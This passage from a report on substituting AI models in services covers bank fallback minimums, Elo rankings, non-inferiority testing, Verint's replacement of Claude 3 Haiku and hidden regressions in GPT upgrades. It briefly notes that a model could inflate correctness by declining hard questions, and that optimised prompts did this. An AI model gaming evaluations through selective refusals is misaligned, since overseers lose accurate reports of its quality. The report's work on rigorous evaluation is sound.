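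Shelby somewhat overstates how far the existing rules ignore wrong answers. In its statement, the PRA already places a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" outside its impact tolerance, and tells firms to test for loss of integrity as well as availability. ISO 22301 defines a disruption as an "unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery" of products and services, which easily covers 15 missed frauds. The final draft of ISO's general vocabulary, *Security and resilience* (2025), defines it more narrowly as an event that interrupts normal functions. The rules lack a way to quantify the integrity of a model's judgements. Shelby proposes setting a minimum level beforehand, monitoring the model against it, and switching to the fallback when the model falls below it. He concedes that this is harder for a model that the firm reaches over the internet, since the provider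 may change it without notice.

A bank that discovers the missed frauds must decide whether to keep the service running. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it. The FCA says that resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of leaving it off until the firm has fixed the fault. So the bank could reasonably use a substitute that fails the minimum for a night, since that might still be better than holding every payment. It should then record the night as a breach, not quietly lower the minimum to fit.

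### Choosing a fallback by its Elo gap

A second proposal from July 2026, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), starts with the models instead of the service. It suggests that a financial firm rank models by their published benchmark results in its area of business. Each model's fallback would be the next-highest-ranked model from a different provider, provided the gap between them is acceptable. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but the paper describes a research method and doesn't claim to represent the bank's practice.

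The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Hudson collected results for 288 models on 452 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the kind of work they exercise, such as processing information or analysing data. Within each kind of work, any two models with scores on the same benchmark play a match, and the higher score wins. All models start at 1500. If model i has rating R_i and its opponent has R_j, its expected result E_i and the change in its rating are

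$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad \Delta R_i = 32\,w_b\,(S_i - E_i)$$

where S_i is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The weight w_b is high for benchmarks that still separate the best models, that many recent models have taken and that the newest ones still take. A model rated 1600 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1500. On a benchmark with a weight of 0.5, it gains 5.8 points by winning and drops 10.2 by losing.

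After twenty rounds of all the matches, Hudson rescales the ratings so that the average is 50 points and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, is 10. A model with 60 points is therefore in roughly the top sixth. The score for a banking domain, such as payments or customer management, is the average over the kinds of work in that domain.

Hudson writes that the gap measures how much performance a firm loses by switching, and that a fallback two points below the incumbent is materially different from one ten points below. This is a good way to draw up a shortlist. No bank can run its own tests on 288 models, partly because each would first have to pass security and supplier checks. Choosing a fallback from another provider also protects the bank if it loses access to all of one provider's models.

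The bank still can't tell from the gap whether a substitute will escalate 95 frauds out of 100. The gap measures relative standing, and a model that wins a benchmark by a tenth of a point gets the same credit as one that wins by twenty points. The gap also depends on which other models are rated. Suppose two models have unscaled ratings 100 points apart and the standard deviation is 100, so that the gap is ten points. If new models widen the standard deviation to 125, the gap shrinks to eight even if neither model's unscaled rating has changed. Hudson reports that established models typically shift by less than two points between runs, but the smaller gap in his example is also two points.

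The evidence behind the rating would be only distantly related to the invented bank's task. Hudson's payments domain is based entirely on processing information, to which he maps more than 300 benchmarks, and he notes that widely used tests of financial-crime investigation are scarce. The score also excludes speed and cost. The bank might find that a model two points below its incumbent escalates 91% of frauds, and that another model ten points below escalates 96% and sends staff 380 alerts. The first model has the higher Elo rating, but only the second could meet the bank's minimum.

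Hudson would probably agree with much of this. He treats the scores as a screening tool, warns that a good average can hide a critical weakness, and would base the final choice on an evaluation designed for the specific use. But that evaluation needs a pass mark, which has to come from an analysis of harm like the bank's.

### Changing the work around the substitute

If no model meets the minimum, the bank can change what it needs the model to do. It might postpone the 800 least urgent payments and have the substitute sort only the other 1,200. It might borrow eight investigators from another department, so that staff can read 800 alerts a day. Or it might use a fixed rule that sends 200 large payments to new recipients straight to staff. The table assumes that the postponed payments contain the usual share of frauds, and that the 200 large payments contain 40 of the night's 100 frauds.

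| Arrangement | Frauds the substitute must escalate | Harmless payments it can escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 95 of 100 (95%) | 305 of 1,900 (16%) |
| 800 payments postponed | 57 of 60 (95%) | 343 of 1,140 (30%) |
| Twice the staff | 95 of 100 (95%) | 705 of 1,900 (37%) |
| Fixed rule for large payments | 55 of 60 (92%) | 145 of 1,740 (8%) |
| Fixed rule and twice the staff | 55 of 60 (92%) | 545 of 1,740 (31%) |

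Postponing payments nearly doubles the share of harmless ones that the substitute can wrongly escalate, and gives it 18 seconds per alert instead of 10.8. But the backlog grows to 1,600 waiting customers after two nights. If the bank's analysis shows that a delay of more than two days does serious harm, the arrangement must end after two days, however well the model performs. The minimum acceptable service should therefore specify payment volume separately, with its own time limit.

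Extra staff help with false alarms, but they can't catch the frauds that the substitute releases, because nobody reviews those payments. The fixed rule helps with missed frauds, since the model can now miss five of the 60 it receives. But the rule also uses half the team's capacity, so the model has to raise far fewer false alarms. A weak model prone to raising too many alarms would do worse under the rule alone than with no rule. With both the rule and the extra staff, both requirements are easier to meet than on an ordinary night.

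These figures hold only if staff recognise every fraud that reaches them. If they recognise 98%, and the substitute escalates 95 frauds a night, the bank misses about seven a night instead of five and loses £69,000 over five nights. To keep losses within £50,000, the substitute would have to escalate 97% of frauds. Borrowed investigators who are new to the work might recognise only 95%, and then the substitute would have to escalate every fraud.

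## Verint replaces a retiring model: testing that the substitute is not worse

The invented bank could use the money it stood to lose to set its minimum acceptable service. An organisation that can't put a figure on the harm has to compare a substitute with the model it already uses. Verint Systems, an American company whose software helps call-centre staff answer customers' questions, was in this position when Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement. Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades, and its method is a good standard for judging how Verint chose a replacement.

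### The non-inferiority trial

Normally a new drug has to beat a placebo. If an effective treatment for a serious illness already exists, giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug can be less effective than the existing one, but by no more than a set amount called the non-inferiority margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the rules in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

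For two AI models, the tester subtracts the incumbent's success rate from the substitute's and puts a 95% confidence interval around the difference. With a margin of five percentage points, the substitute passes if the lower end of the interval is above −5. The upper end doesn't matter because a much better substitute is also acceptable. The FDA subtracts in the opposite order and checks the upper end, which gives the same result.

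| Substitute minus incumbent (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Passes with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (−3 to +1) | No | Yes |
| −3 (−4.5 to −1.5) | Yes | Yes |
| −1 (−9 to +7) | No | No |

The substitute in the second row is almost certainly worse than the incumbent. It passes because the organisation had decided beforehand that it could accept a loss of that size. The substitute in the third row scored closer to the incumbent but fails, because the test was too small to rule out a loss of nine points.

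*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which applies non-inferiority testing to AI systems, warns that "failure to detect a difference is not equivalence". People often make this mistake with results like the third, reporting "no significant difference" and treating the two models as equal. Suppose an incumbent gets 45 of 50 cases right and a substitute gets 41 of another 50. The interval for the difference runs from −21.5 to +5.5 points, so the difference is not significant, yet the substitute could easily be 15 points worse. Anyone who wanted a weak model to pass such a test could use fewer cases.

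The tester has to set the margin before the test, because any substitute can pass if the margin is picked afterwards. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting it late, since it is hard to convince anyone that the results didn't influence the choice. In AI research, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, registered a margin of two points before one of its experiments and kept it for every later comparison of accuracy.

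The FDA also limits how wide the margin can be. Its guidance describes the evaluation of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with 2.1 points at the lower end of the confidence interval. A margin of 2.1 points would have allowed a drug with no benefit to pass. Reteplase therefore had to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase.

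For an AI model, the equivalent ceiling on the margin is the incumbent's whole advantage over doing without it. If the incumbent flags 95% of a medical practice's urgent patients and a fixed rule flags 85%, a margin of ten points could allow a substitute no better than the rule to pass. The practice can run the same stored cases through the incumbent, the substitute and the rule, whereas a drug trial usually has to take the placebo's result from older studies.

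A badly run trial can also make two treatments look equally good. Carelessness usually makes a new drug fail a trial meant to prove it is better, but it can make the drug pass a non-inferiority trial. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if one patient in ten takes the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A test of AI models goes wrong in the same way if the software sends some of the substitute's requests to the incumbent without anyone noticing, if the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or if the cases are too easy, like the software flaws that every model found in Anthropic's June comparison.

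*Through the looking glass*, a paper on non-inferiority trials, points out that these trials have no internal check on whether they could have detected a difference. A tester of AI models can easily add one by including a model known to be too weak. If that model also passes, the test can't tell an adequate substitute from an inadequate one.

Quality can decline over a series of replacements even if each trial is sound. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard that the next one has to match. If an incumbent is right 90% of the time and each successor is three points worse, four replacements bring the service down to 78%, even though each drop is within a five-point margin. Verint reports that its models come up for replacement about once a year, so this could take only four years.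 *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, proposes tying the margin to the original treatment's results. For AI models, this means comparing every successor with the first incumbent's saved answers and scores.

### The number of cases

A tester can estimate beforehand how many cases each model needs:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

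Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true success rates and δ is the margin. The error α is the chance of passing a substitute that is worse by the full margin, and the power, 1 − β, is the chance of passing one that is equally good. With an error of 2.5% and a power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If both models are right 90% of the time, a five-point margin needs about 565 cases per model and a two-point margin about 3,530.

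Testing a slightly worse substitute takes more cases. If its true rate is 88%, it is inside a five-point margin but only three points above the limit. Replacing δ with three points gives about 1,700 cases. A tester who expects the substitute to be weaker, as is usual, should plan for this larger number.

These figures assume that each model gets its own cases, so one may get more hard cases by luck. Giving both models the same cases largely removes that luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between their scores is usually about the variance of one model's score, rather than the sum of both. This halves the number of cases needed, to about 280 shared cases for a five-point margin and 1,770 for a two-point margin.

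Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, gives a worked example. On 542 programming tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 366, and a heavily compressed one with 7 billion solved 363. Only the tasks on which they disagreed carry information about the difference. The smaller model alone solved b = 48 tasks, and the larger alone solved c = 45. The standard error of the difference is

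$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

Patodiya's 90% interval for the smaller model's lead runs from −2.4 to +3.5 points, so the model passes a test that allows it to be up to three points worse. If each model had been given its own set of 542 tasks, the standard error would have been about 2.9 points and the interval would have reached −4.1, so the model would have failed. Patodiya acknowledges choosing the three-point margin after seeing the data, which makes the pass weaker evidence.

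Asking each question several times makes it possible to detect still smaller differences. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the models answer different problems, once each, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant. Giving them the same problems lowers this to eight, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between two and four. The repeated answers don't count as new cases, and treating them as independent understates the error. The software described in *evalci* can avoid this by resampling all the answers to a question together.

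Many tests are less precise than their authors think. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, the test would have needed four times as many cases to be as precise as it appeared.

### A fixed limit instead of a comparison

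A fixed limit, like the medical practice's or the bank's, needs different arithmetic. Suppose the substitute has to flag at least 95% of real problems, and the tester wants 95% confidence that it does. The smallest possible test uses 59 real problems, and the model has to flag every one. A model with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would manage this with a probability of

$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$$

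This test needs few real problems, but it often fails models that are good enough. A model whose true sensitivity is 97%, comfortably above the limit, has only a one-in-six chance of catching 59 in a row. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 630 real problems and can then allow about 22 misses. The invented bank, with 100 frauds a night, would collect 630 in a week. If the model's true sensitivity were 96%, the tester would need about 2,700.

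### Verint's six steps

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions and several languages. Given a question and a ranked set of source texts, its model writes an answer with citations, using only those texts. The model has to reply in XML, a strict format that other software can read, and set a flag when it can't answer.

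Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the three Claude 3 models that Anthropic announced in March 2024. Verint was therefore replacing one small model with another, often a newer and better one, so the case shows little about how much a service loses when a frontier model becomes unavailable. The case is useful for its method, in which Verint eliminated candidates in six steps.

| Step | What Verint did | Eliminated |
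|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vetted models for bias, privacy, licence, cost and regions | Many models, before any test |
| 2 | Checked that they could keep to the XML format | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
| 3 | Counted "I don't know" replies and compared correctness with the incumbent | None yet |
| 4 | Removed models that were less correct, slower or readier to decline | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
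| 5 | Checked style and tried to repair it through the prompt | Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode |
| 6 | Chose by region, file handling, price and quality | The other finalists |

Verint ran the easy checks early so that it didn't have to grade models it could never have used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on speed alone. It was more correct than the incumbent, but its median response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for Claude 3 Haiku.

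Verint counts "I don't know" separately from wrong answers because an employee who gets no answer can look for it elsewhere, but may pass a confident wrong answer on to the customer. Most automatic scores treat the two as equally bad. If the scoring ignored refusals, a model could score well by declining every difficult question, so Verint also treats a high rate of "I don't know" as a fault.

### Grading the graders

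Eleven sets of answers to nearly 300 questions total more than 3,000, too many for people to read at every migration. Casey and colleagues used AI graders, but first tested them against people. Three assessors judged 55 answers to questions from Verint's test set and 66 from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that draw on several texts. They also judged 25 from another public set, SQuAD, without seeing the automatic grades.

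Human assessors make mistakes too. One question was "My husband is a pensioner, am I affected by the benefits cap?", and the model answered no. Under the source text, the cap could apply if one partner was below pension age. One assessor misread the text and marked the answer correct, another marked it incorrect, and the third called it irrelevant. The three discussed such cases and agreed on rules, such as marking an answer wrong if the question asks for a list and the answer leaves out any item.

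The best grader was Claude 4 Sonnet with a prompt that included the source text and told the model to trust the source over the sample answer. On Verint's own questions, it accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it accepted 88% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A ready-made "relevance" score from RAGAS, a popular testing toolkit, accepted 81% of both the correct and the wrong answers to Verint's questions, so it didn't distinguish between them.

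These rates come from very few answers. On Verint's own questions, the grader had accepted 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones. Casey and colleagues therefore used Bayesian statistics, which represent an uncertain quantity by a spread of plausible values. Call the share of correct answers that the grader accepts a, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts b. Starting from no opinion about either, the counts give

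$$a \sim \text{Beta}(38, 4), \qquad b \sim \text{Beta}(6, 10)$$

where Beta is a standard distribution for unknown proportions. The plausible range for b is wide, from 19% to 58%. The next step turns each grade into a probability that the answer is really correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{1-a}{2-a-b}$$

At the average rates, an accepted answer counts as 71% correct and a rejected one as 13%. A computer then draws many plausible pairs of a and b, and for each pair it draws a plausible difference between the two models. The interval is the middle 90% of these differences.

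This gives the uncertainty about the grader its proper place, but the formulas contain a questionable assumption. They treat every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong before the grader sees it, which pulls all the models towards 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an older correction from medical testing instead. If the grader accepts a share p of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is estimated as

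$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

The grader accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers to Verint's questions. Verint's method estimates the model's true accuracy at 60.8%, while the standard correction puts it at about 84%. Qwen3-32B's lead over the incumbent was about 17 points in the raw grades. Verint's method reduces that lead to 9.8 points, while the standard correction raises it to about 32 points, with very large uncertainty.

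*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that grading more answers automatically makes the acceptance rate more precise but can't remove that uncertainty about the grader's own errors. People have to read more answers, especially wrong ones. Verint had to drop SQuAD because the SQuAD sample contained too few wrong answers to show how often the graders accepted them.

Casey and colleagues also assume that the grader makes the same errors with every model. They argue that because the grader has a reference answer, it is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the model it is grading. But in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one AI grader separated right from wrong biology answers fairly well for a Qwen model and barely at all for a Gemma model. Applying one model's calibration to both can make the worse model appear better with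 high confidence, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Verint's 55 hand-graded answers were spread across all its models, with only a handful from each. Before a final choice, people should grade a proper sample from the incumbent and from each finalist.

### Verint's results

The table gives the share of "I don't know" replies and the difference in correctness from Claude 3 Haiku, in points, with 90% intervals.

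| Model | "I don't know", own set | Correctness, own set | "I don't know", HotpotQA | Correctness, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.7% | – | 5.5% | – |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3% | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | 8.0% | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | 7.5% | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | 3.5% | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) |
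| Qwen3-235B | 1.1% | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | 4.5% | +5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) |
| Nova Pro | 5.3% | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | 4.0% | +6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 4.3% | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | 2.0% | +5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.1% | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | 4.0% | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Nova Lite | 4.3% | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | 10.5% | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.3% | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | 2.5% | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) |
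| Nova Micro | 11.7% | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | 4.0% | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, as the main successor. It was the cheapest finalist, answered in about 0.6 seconds, and was the only one available in all four non-US regions that the paper compares. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave correct answers most often, but it was expensive and available in only one of those regions. Because Qwen3-32B can't process files, Verint added Nova 2 Lite for customers who need that.

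Casey and colleagues write that the two models together cover every region. This is true for text, but their table lists no finalist that can process files in two of the four regions. They don't say whether customers there need the feature. Verint tested the models only in English. For other languages, it relied on the number of languages in each model's training and on Qwen3-32B's record in translation, but a model can translate well and still answer badly from a text in Portuguese. Even in English, the new model can score better on average and still get some questions wrong that the old one got right. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) measures this problem in other migrations.

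The size of Verint's own test set is unclear. The text gives it as 51 questions, but Qwen3-235B replied "I don't know" to 1.06% of questions, and one question out of 51 would be 1.96%. All the rates fit a set of 94 questions, of which Qwen3-235B declined one and the incumbent declined eleven. A set of 51 would give intervals about a third wider than a set of 94.

### Reading the table with a margin

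Casey and colleagues describe Step 4 as removing any model with "a measurable decrease in correctness". This rule is too lenient on a small test, where few decreases are measurable. In practice they applied a much stricter rule. They dropped Gemma 3 27B and Nova Lite because the intervals included negative values, which meant the researchers couldn't be confident of an improvement. This required evidence that a substitute was better than the incumbent, although Verint's stated aim was only to avoid getting worse.

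A non-inferiority margin of five points would have kept both models, whose intervals go no lower than −4.8. It would still have excluded Nova Micro, which fails on both test sets. The extra candidates might have been useful. For example, a company can run Gemma 3 27B on its own machines, which protects it against the kind of retirement that caused this migration.

This second reading is also open to the European agency's objection, because the five-point margin was picked after seeing −4.8. It also depends on using 90% intervals. At the 95% level the FDA normally expects, both models' intervals would extend to about −5.8 and narrowly miss the margin. Medicine sometimes accepts 90%. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia that used a 90% interval and an eight-point margin.

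Verint could have used its own traffic to set a margin before the test. If each chat contains one question, each percentage point added to the error rate means 53,000 more wrong answers a month. A five-point margin would allow 265,000 more, which looks generous.

Nova Lite also declined more HotpotQA questions than the incumbent, 21 out of 200 compared with 11. A rough 90% interval for that increase runs from 0.5 to 9 percentage points. Verint's rules eliminate a model for a significant increase in refusals on any test set, so Nova Lite probably should have been eliminated for its refusals. The correctness figures appear to cover only questions that both models answered, so they don't reflect these refusals.

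The most serious problem is that grader errors shrink the differences between models towards zero. With the standard correction, the intervals for Verint's own questions would be about three times as wide, and the lower end of Gemma's would be about −16 points. The test could then not show that any model near the incumbent's level was within five points of it. On HotpotQA, where the grader was more accurate, Gemma and Nova Lite would probably still pass.

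This problem affects the finalists much less, because multiplying a difference by three doesn't change its sign. A model that was better than the incumbent by Verint's method is still better by the standard one. A margin, however, is meaningful only if the scale is right. Verint demanded improvement, which was stricter than its aim required, but this was about the only demand the data could support with so few questions and such an imperfect grader.

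A larger test would have allowed a smaller, fairer margin. If both models are right 90% of the time, 94 shared questions can reliably show only that the substitute is no more than about nine points worse, even with a perfect grader. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 280 questions with a perfect grader and about 1,400 with Verint's, assuming the error rates of Verint's grader are known exactly.

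Testing more candidates raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. Suppose ten substitutes were all worse by exactly the margin. With 90% intervals, each would have a 5% chance of passing on one test set, and if their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Verint reduced this risk by requiring candidates to pass on two test sets. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons before claiming that one model beats another.

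It is also unclear whether the incumbent, Claude 3 Haiku, was good enough. The standard correction gives an estimate that it answered only about half of Verint's own questions correctly, plus or minus 25 percentage points. Verint assumed its quality was sufficient because customers were using it, but could have tested that assumption against a fixed minimum by hand-grading a few hundred more answers.

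### A prompt written for another model

Every candidate used a prompt that Verint had refined for Claude 3 Haiku. This put the candidates at a disadvantage, but Gemma and Nova Lite still matched Haiku. After choosing the finalists, Casey and colleagues tried to find better prompts, and they report the results for Nova 2 Lite.

They tried three approaches. The first was rewriting the prompt by hand, following advice from Amazon, which makes the Nova models. One version put the key instructions in capitals, and another also asked the model to quote evidence. The second was Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser. The third was MIPROv2, a program that generates variations of a prompt and keeps those that score best on training questions. The table compares each new prompt with the original one.

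| Prompt for Nova 2 Lite | "I don't know", own set | Correctness, own set | "I don't know", HotpotQA | Correctness, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1% | – | 4.0% | – |
| By hand, capitals | 7.4% | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | 5.0% | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| By hand, with evidence | 6.4% | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 5.0% | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's optimiser | 1.1% | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | 2.5% | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
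| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | 7.5% | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | 7.5% | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, scored by the AI grader | 6.4% | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | 6.5% | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |

No prompt was clearly better on both sets. The two MIPROv2 prompts made the model decline about three times as often, which may partly explain why they look good on Verint's own questions, since a model that declines its hardest questions gets a higher share of the rest right. The training probably encouraged declining, because Casey and colleagues had paired half the training questions with the wrong texts and made "I don't know" the right answer to those. The prompts also brought no gain on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, so the improvement on Verint's questions may not last.

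An organisation that suddenly loses a model might therefore reasonably start with the old prompt when it switches to a substitute, at least for a task like answering questions from a text. Evidence from one service and one model can't establish that in general. In Microsoft's Java test, better instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 21 points. The results may differ because Microsoft added knowledge about how to do the job, while Verint mostly reworded instructions that were already complete.

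The prompt change that mattered most to Verint was adding a few examples of correct output. Qwen3-32B had at first failed to keep to the XML format, the same fault that eliminated both GPT-OSS models. The examples quickly fixed this, and Qwen3-32B became the main successor. Casey and colleagues don't report trying the same fix on the GPT-OSS models.

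## Three GPT upgrades: what an average score hides

Verint's new model answered more questions correctly than the old one, but a higher average can hide losses. If a substitute gets ten questions right that the old model got wrong, and seven wrong that the old model got right, it answers three more correctly overall but does worse on seven. An item-level regression is a single test case that the old model handled reliably more often than the new one.

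In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu counted these regressions in three upgrades between OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the flagship of a family that also includes the cheaper Terra and Luna, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

These were upgrades between strong models. The study shows how to find hidden losses and how common they are, but it doesn't measure how much a service would lose by switching to a weaker model.

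### Asking each question fifty times

One right answer from the old model and one wrong answer from the new one may be luck. Xu and Wu therefore asked each model the same 900 public questions 50 times, changing only the model's name in the requests. They took 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer.

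They then sorted the questions into four groups. A question is reliably improved or reliably regressed if the change passes two tests. The success rate has to move by at least 20 percentage points, and Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would split the results so unevenly, has to find the change significant. A question is practically equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies within 20 points either way. Anything else is inconclusive. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 45 times out of 50:

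| New model's correct answers | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | −30 points | Reliably regressed |
| 36 of 50 | −18 points | Inconclusive |
| 43 of 50 | −4 points | Practically equivalent |

Among hundreds of questions, some will look significant by luck. Xu and Wu tightened the significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged questions on average.

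They also checked the whole procedure with a permutation test. For each question, they pooled the 100 results from two models and split them at random into two groups of 50, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They applied the same four-way rule to these groups and repeated the process 1,000 times. In every comparison, at least 95% of the repetitions produced no reliable changes, so chance in the sampling is very unlikely to explain the changes in the real data.

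| Upgrade | Test | Average change (points) | Improved | Regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
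| 5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

All nine comparisons contain reliable regressions. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the average score on instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 25 of the 300 prompts regressed. A customer whose work resembled those 25 prompts would have been worse off after the upgrade, despite the higher average.

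Some changes also cancel out. In mathematics, results changed on 23 of the 100 problems in the first upgrade and 24 in the second, but only 15 differ between GPT-5.4 and Sol. An organisation that skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen fewer changed results than one that made both upgrades.

These shares are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary workload, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, because only 2 of the 30 questions they tried were like this. A service with mostly easy cases would see fewer changes.

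But the 20-point threshold is too loose for a critical task. A model that drops from 49 correct answers out of 50 to 40 makes ten times as many errors, yet under the rule this result is inconclusive. Lowering the threshold alone barely helps, because 50 answers are too few to establish small changes. Detecting a fall from 98% to 90% on a single question takes about 135 answers from each model, based on the sample-size formula for comparing two models and before any correction for testing many questions.

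### One answer, ten or fifty

Most organisations would run each case once on each model and list the cases that went from right to wrong. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions went from right to wrong, but only 87 were reliable regressions. The full data contained 202, so the single run missed more than half.

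An earlier study, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), compared two pairs of small open models, in compressed form, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using ten answers per question. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 points, with performance improving on 15.3% of questions and worsening on 12.7%. Performance fell overall in law but rose in physics, psychology and economics. From Llama 3 to 3.1, it fell in physics and rose in law. For the Llama pair, a single run missed 42% of the changes that ten runs identified.

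Cacioli set a low bar for a reliable change, a difference of at least two correct answers out of ten. If both models have an even chance of answering a question correctly, luck alone produces a difference that large about half the time. His permutation check doesn't solve this, because it appears to swap whole blocks of ten answers between the models, which randomises the direction of each change but not its size. However, many of the Qwen changes are too large to be noise, since half of the questions that changed did so by at least nine answers out of ten.

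Predicting which cases will regress would take less work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this on six model updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities the two models gave to answers worked better on harder mathematics and code. No single signal worked everywhere, so an organisation would have to test a signal on its own task before relying on it.

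A cheaper alternative is to test in two rounds. The organisation runs every case five times on both models, then runs another fifty times the cases that seem to have changed and all those where an error would be serious. It should judge these cases only on the second round, because some will have been picked only because of bad luck in the first. For the most serious cases, it should save fifty of the incumbent's answers to each while that model is still available, since a single answer can't show how reliable the incumbent was.

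### When other software reads the answer

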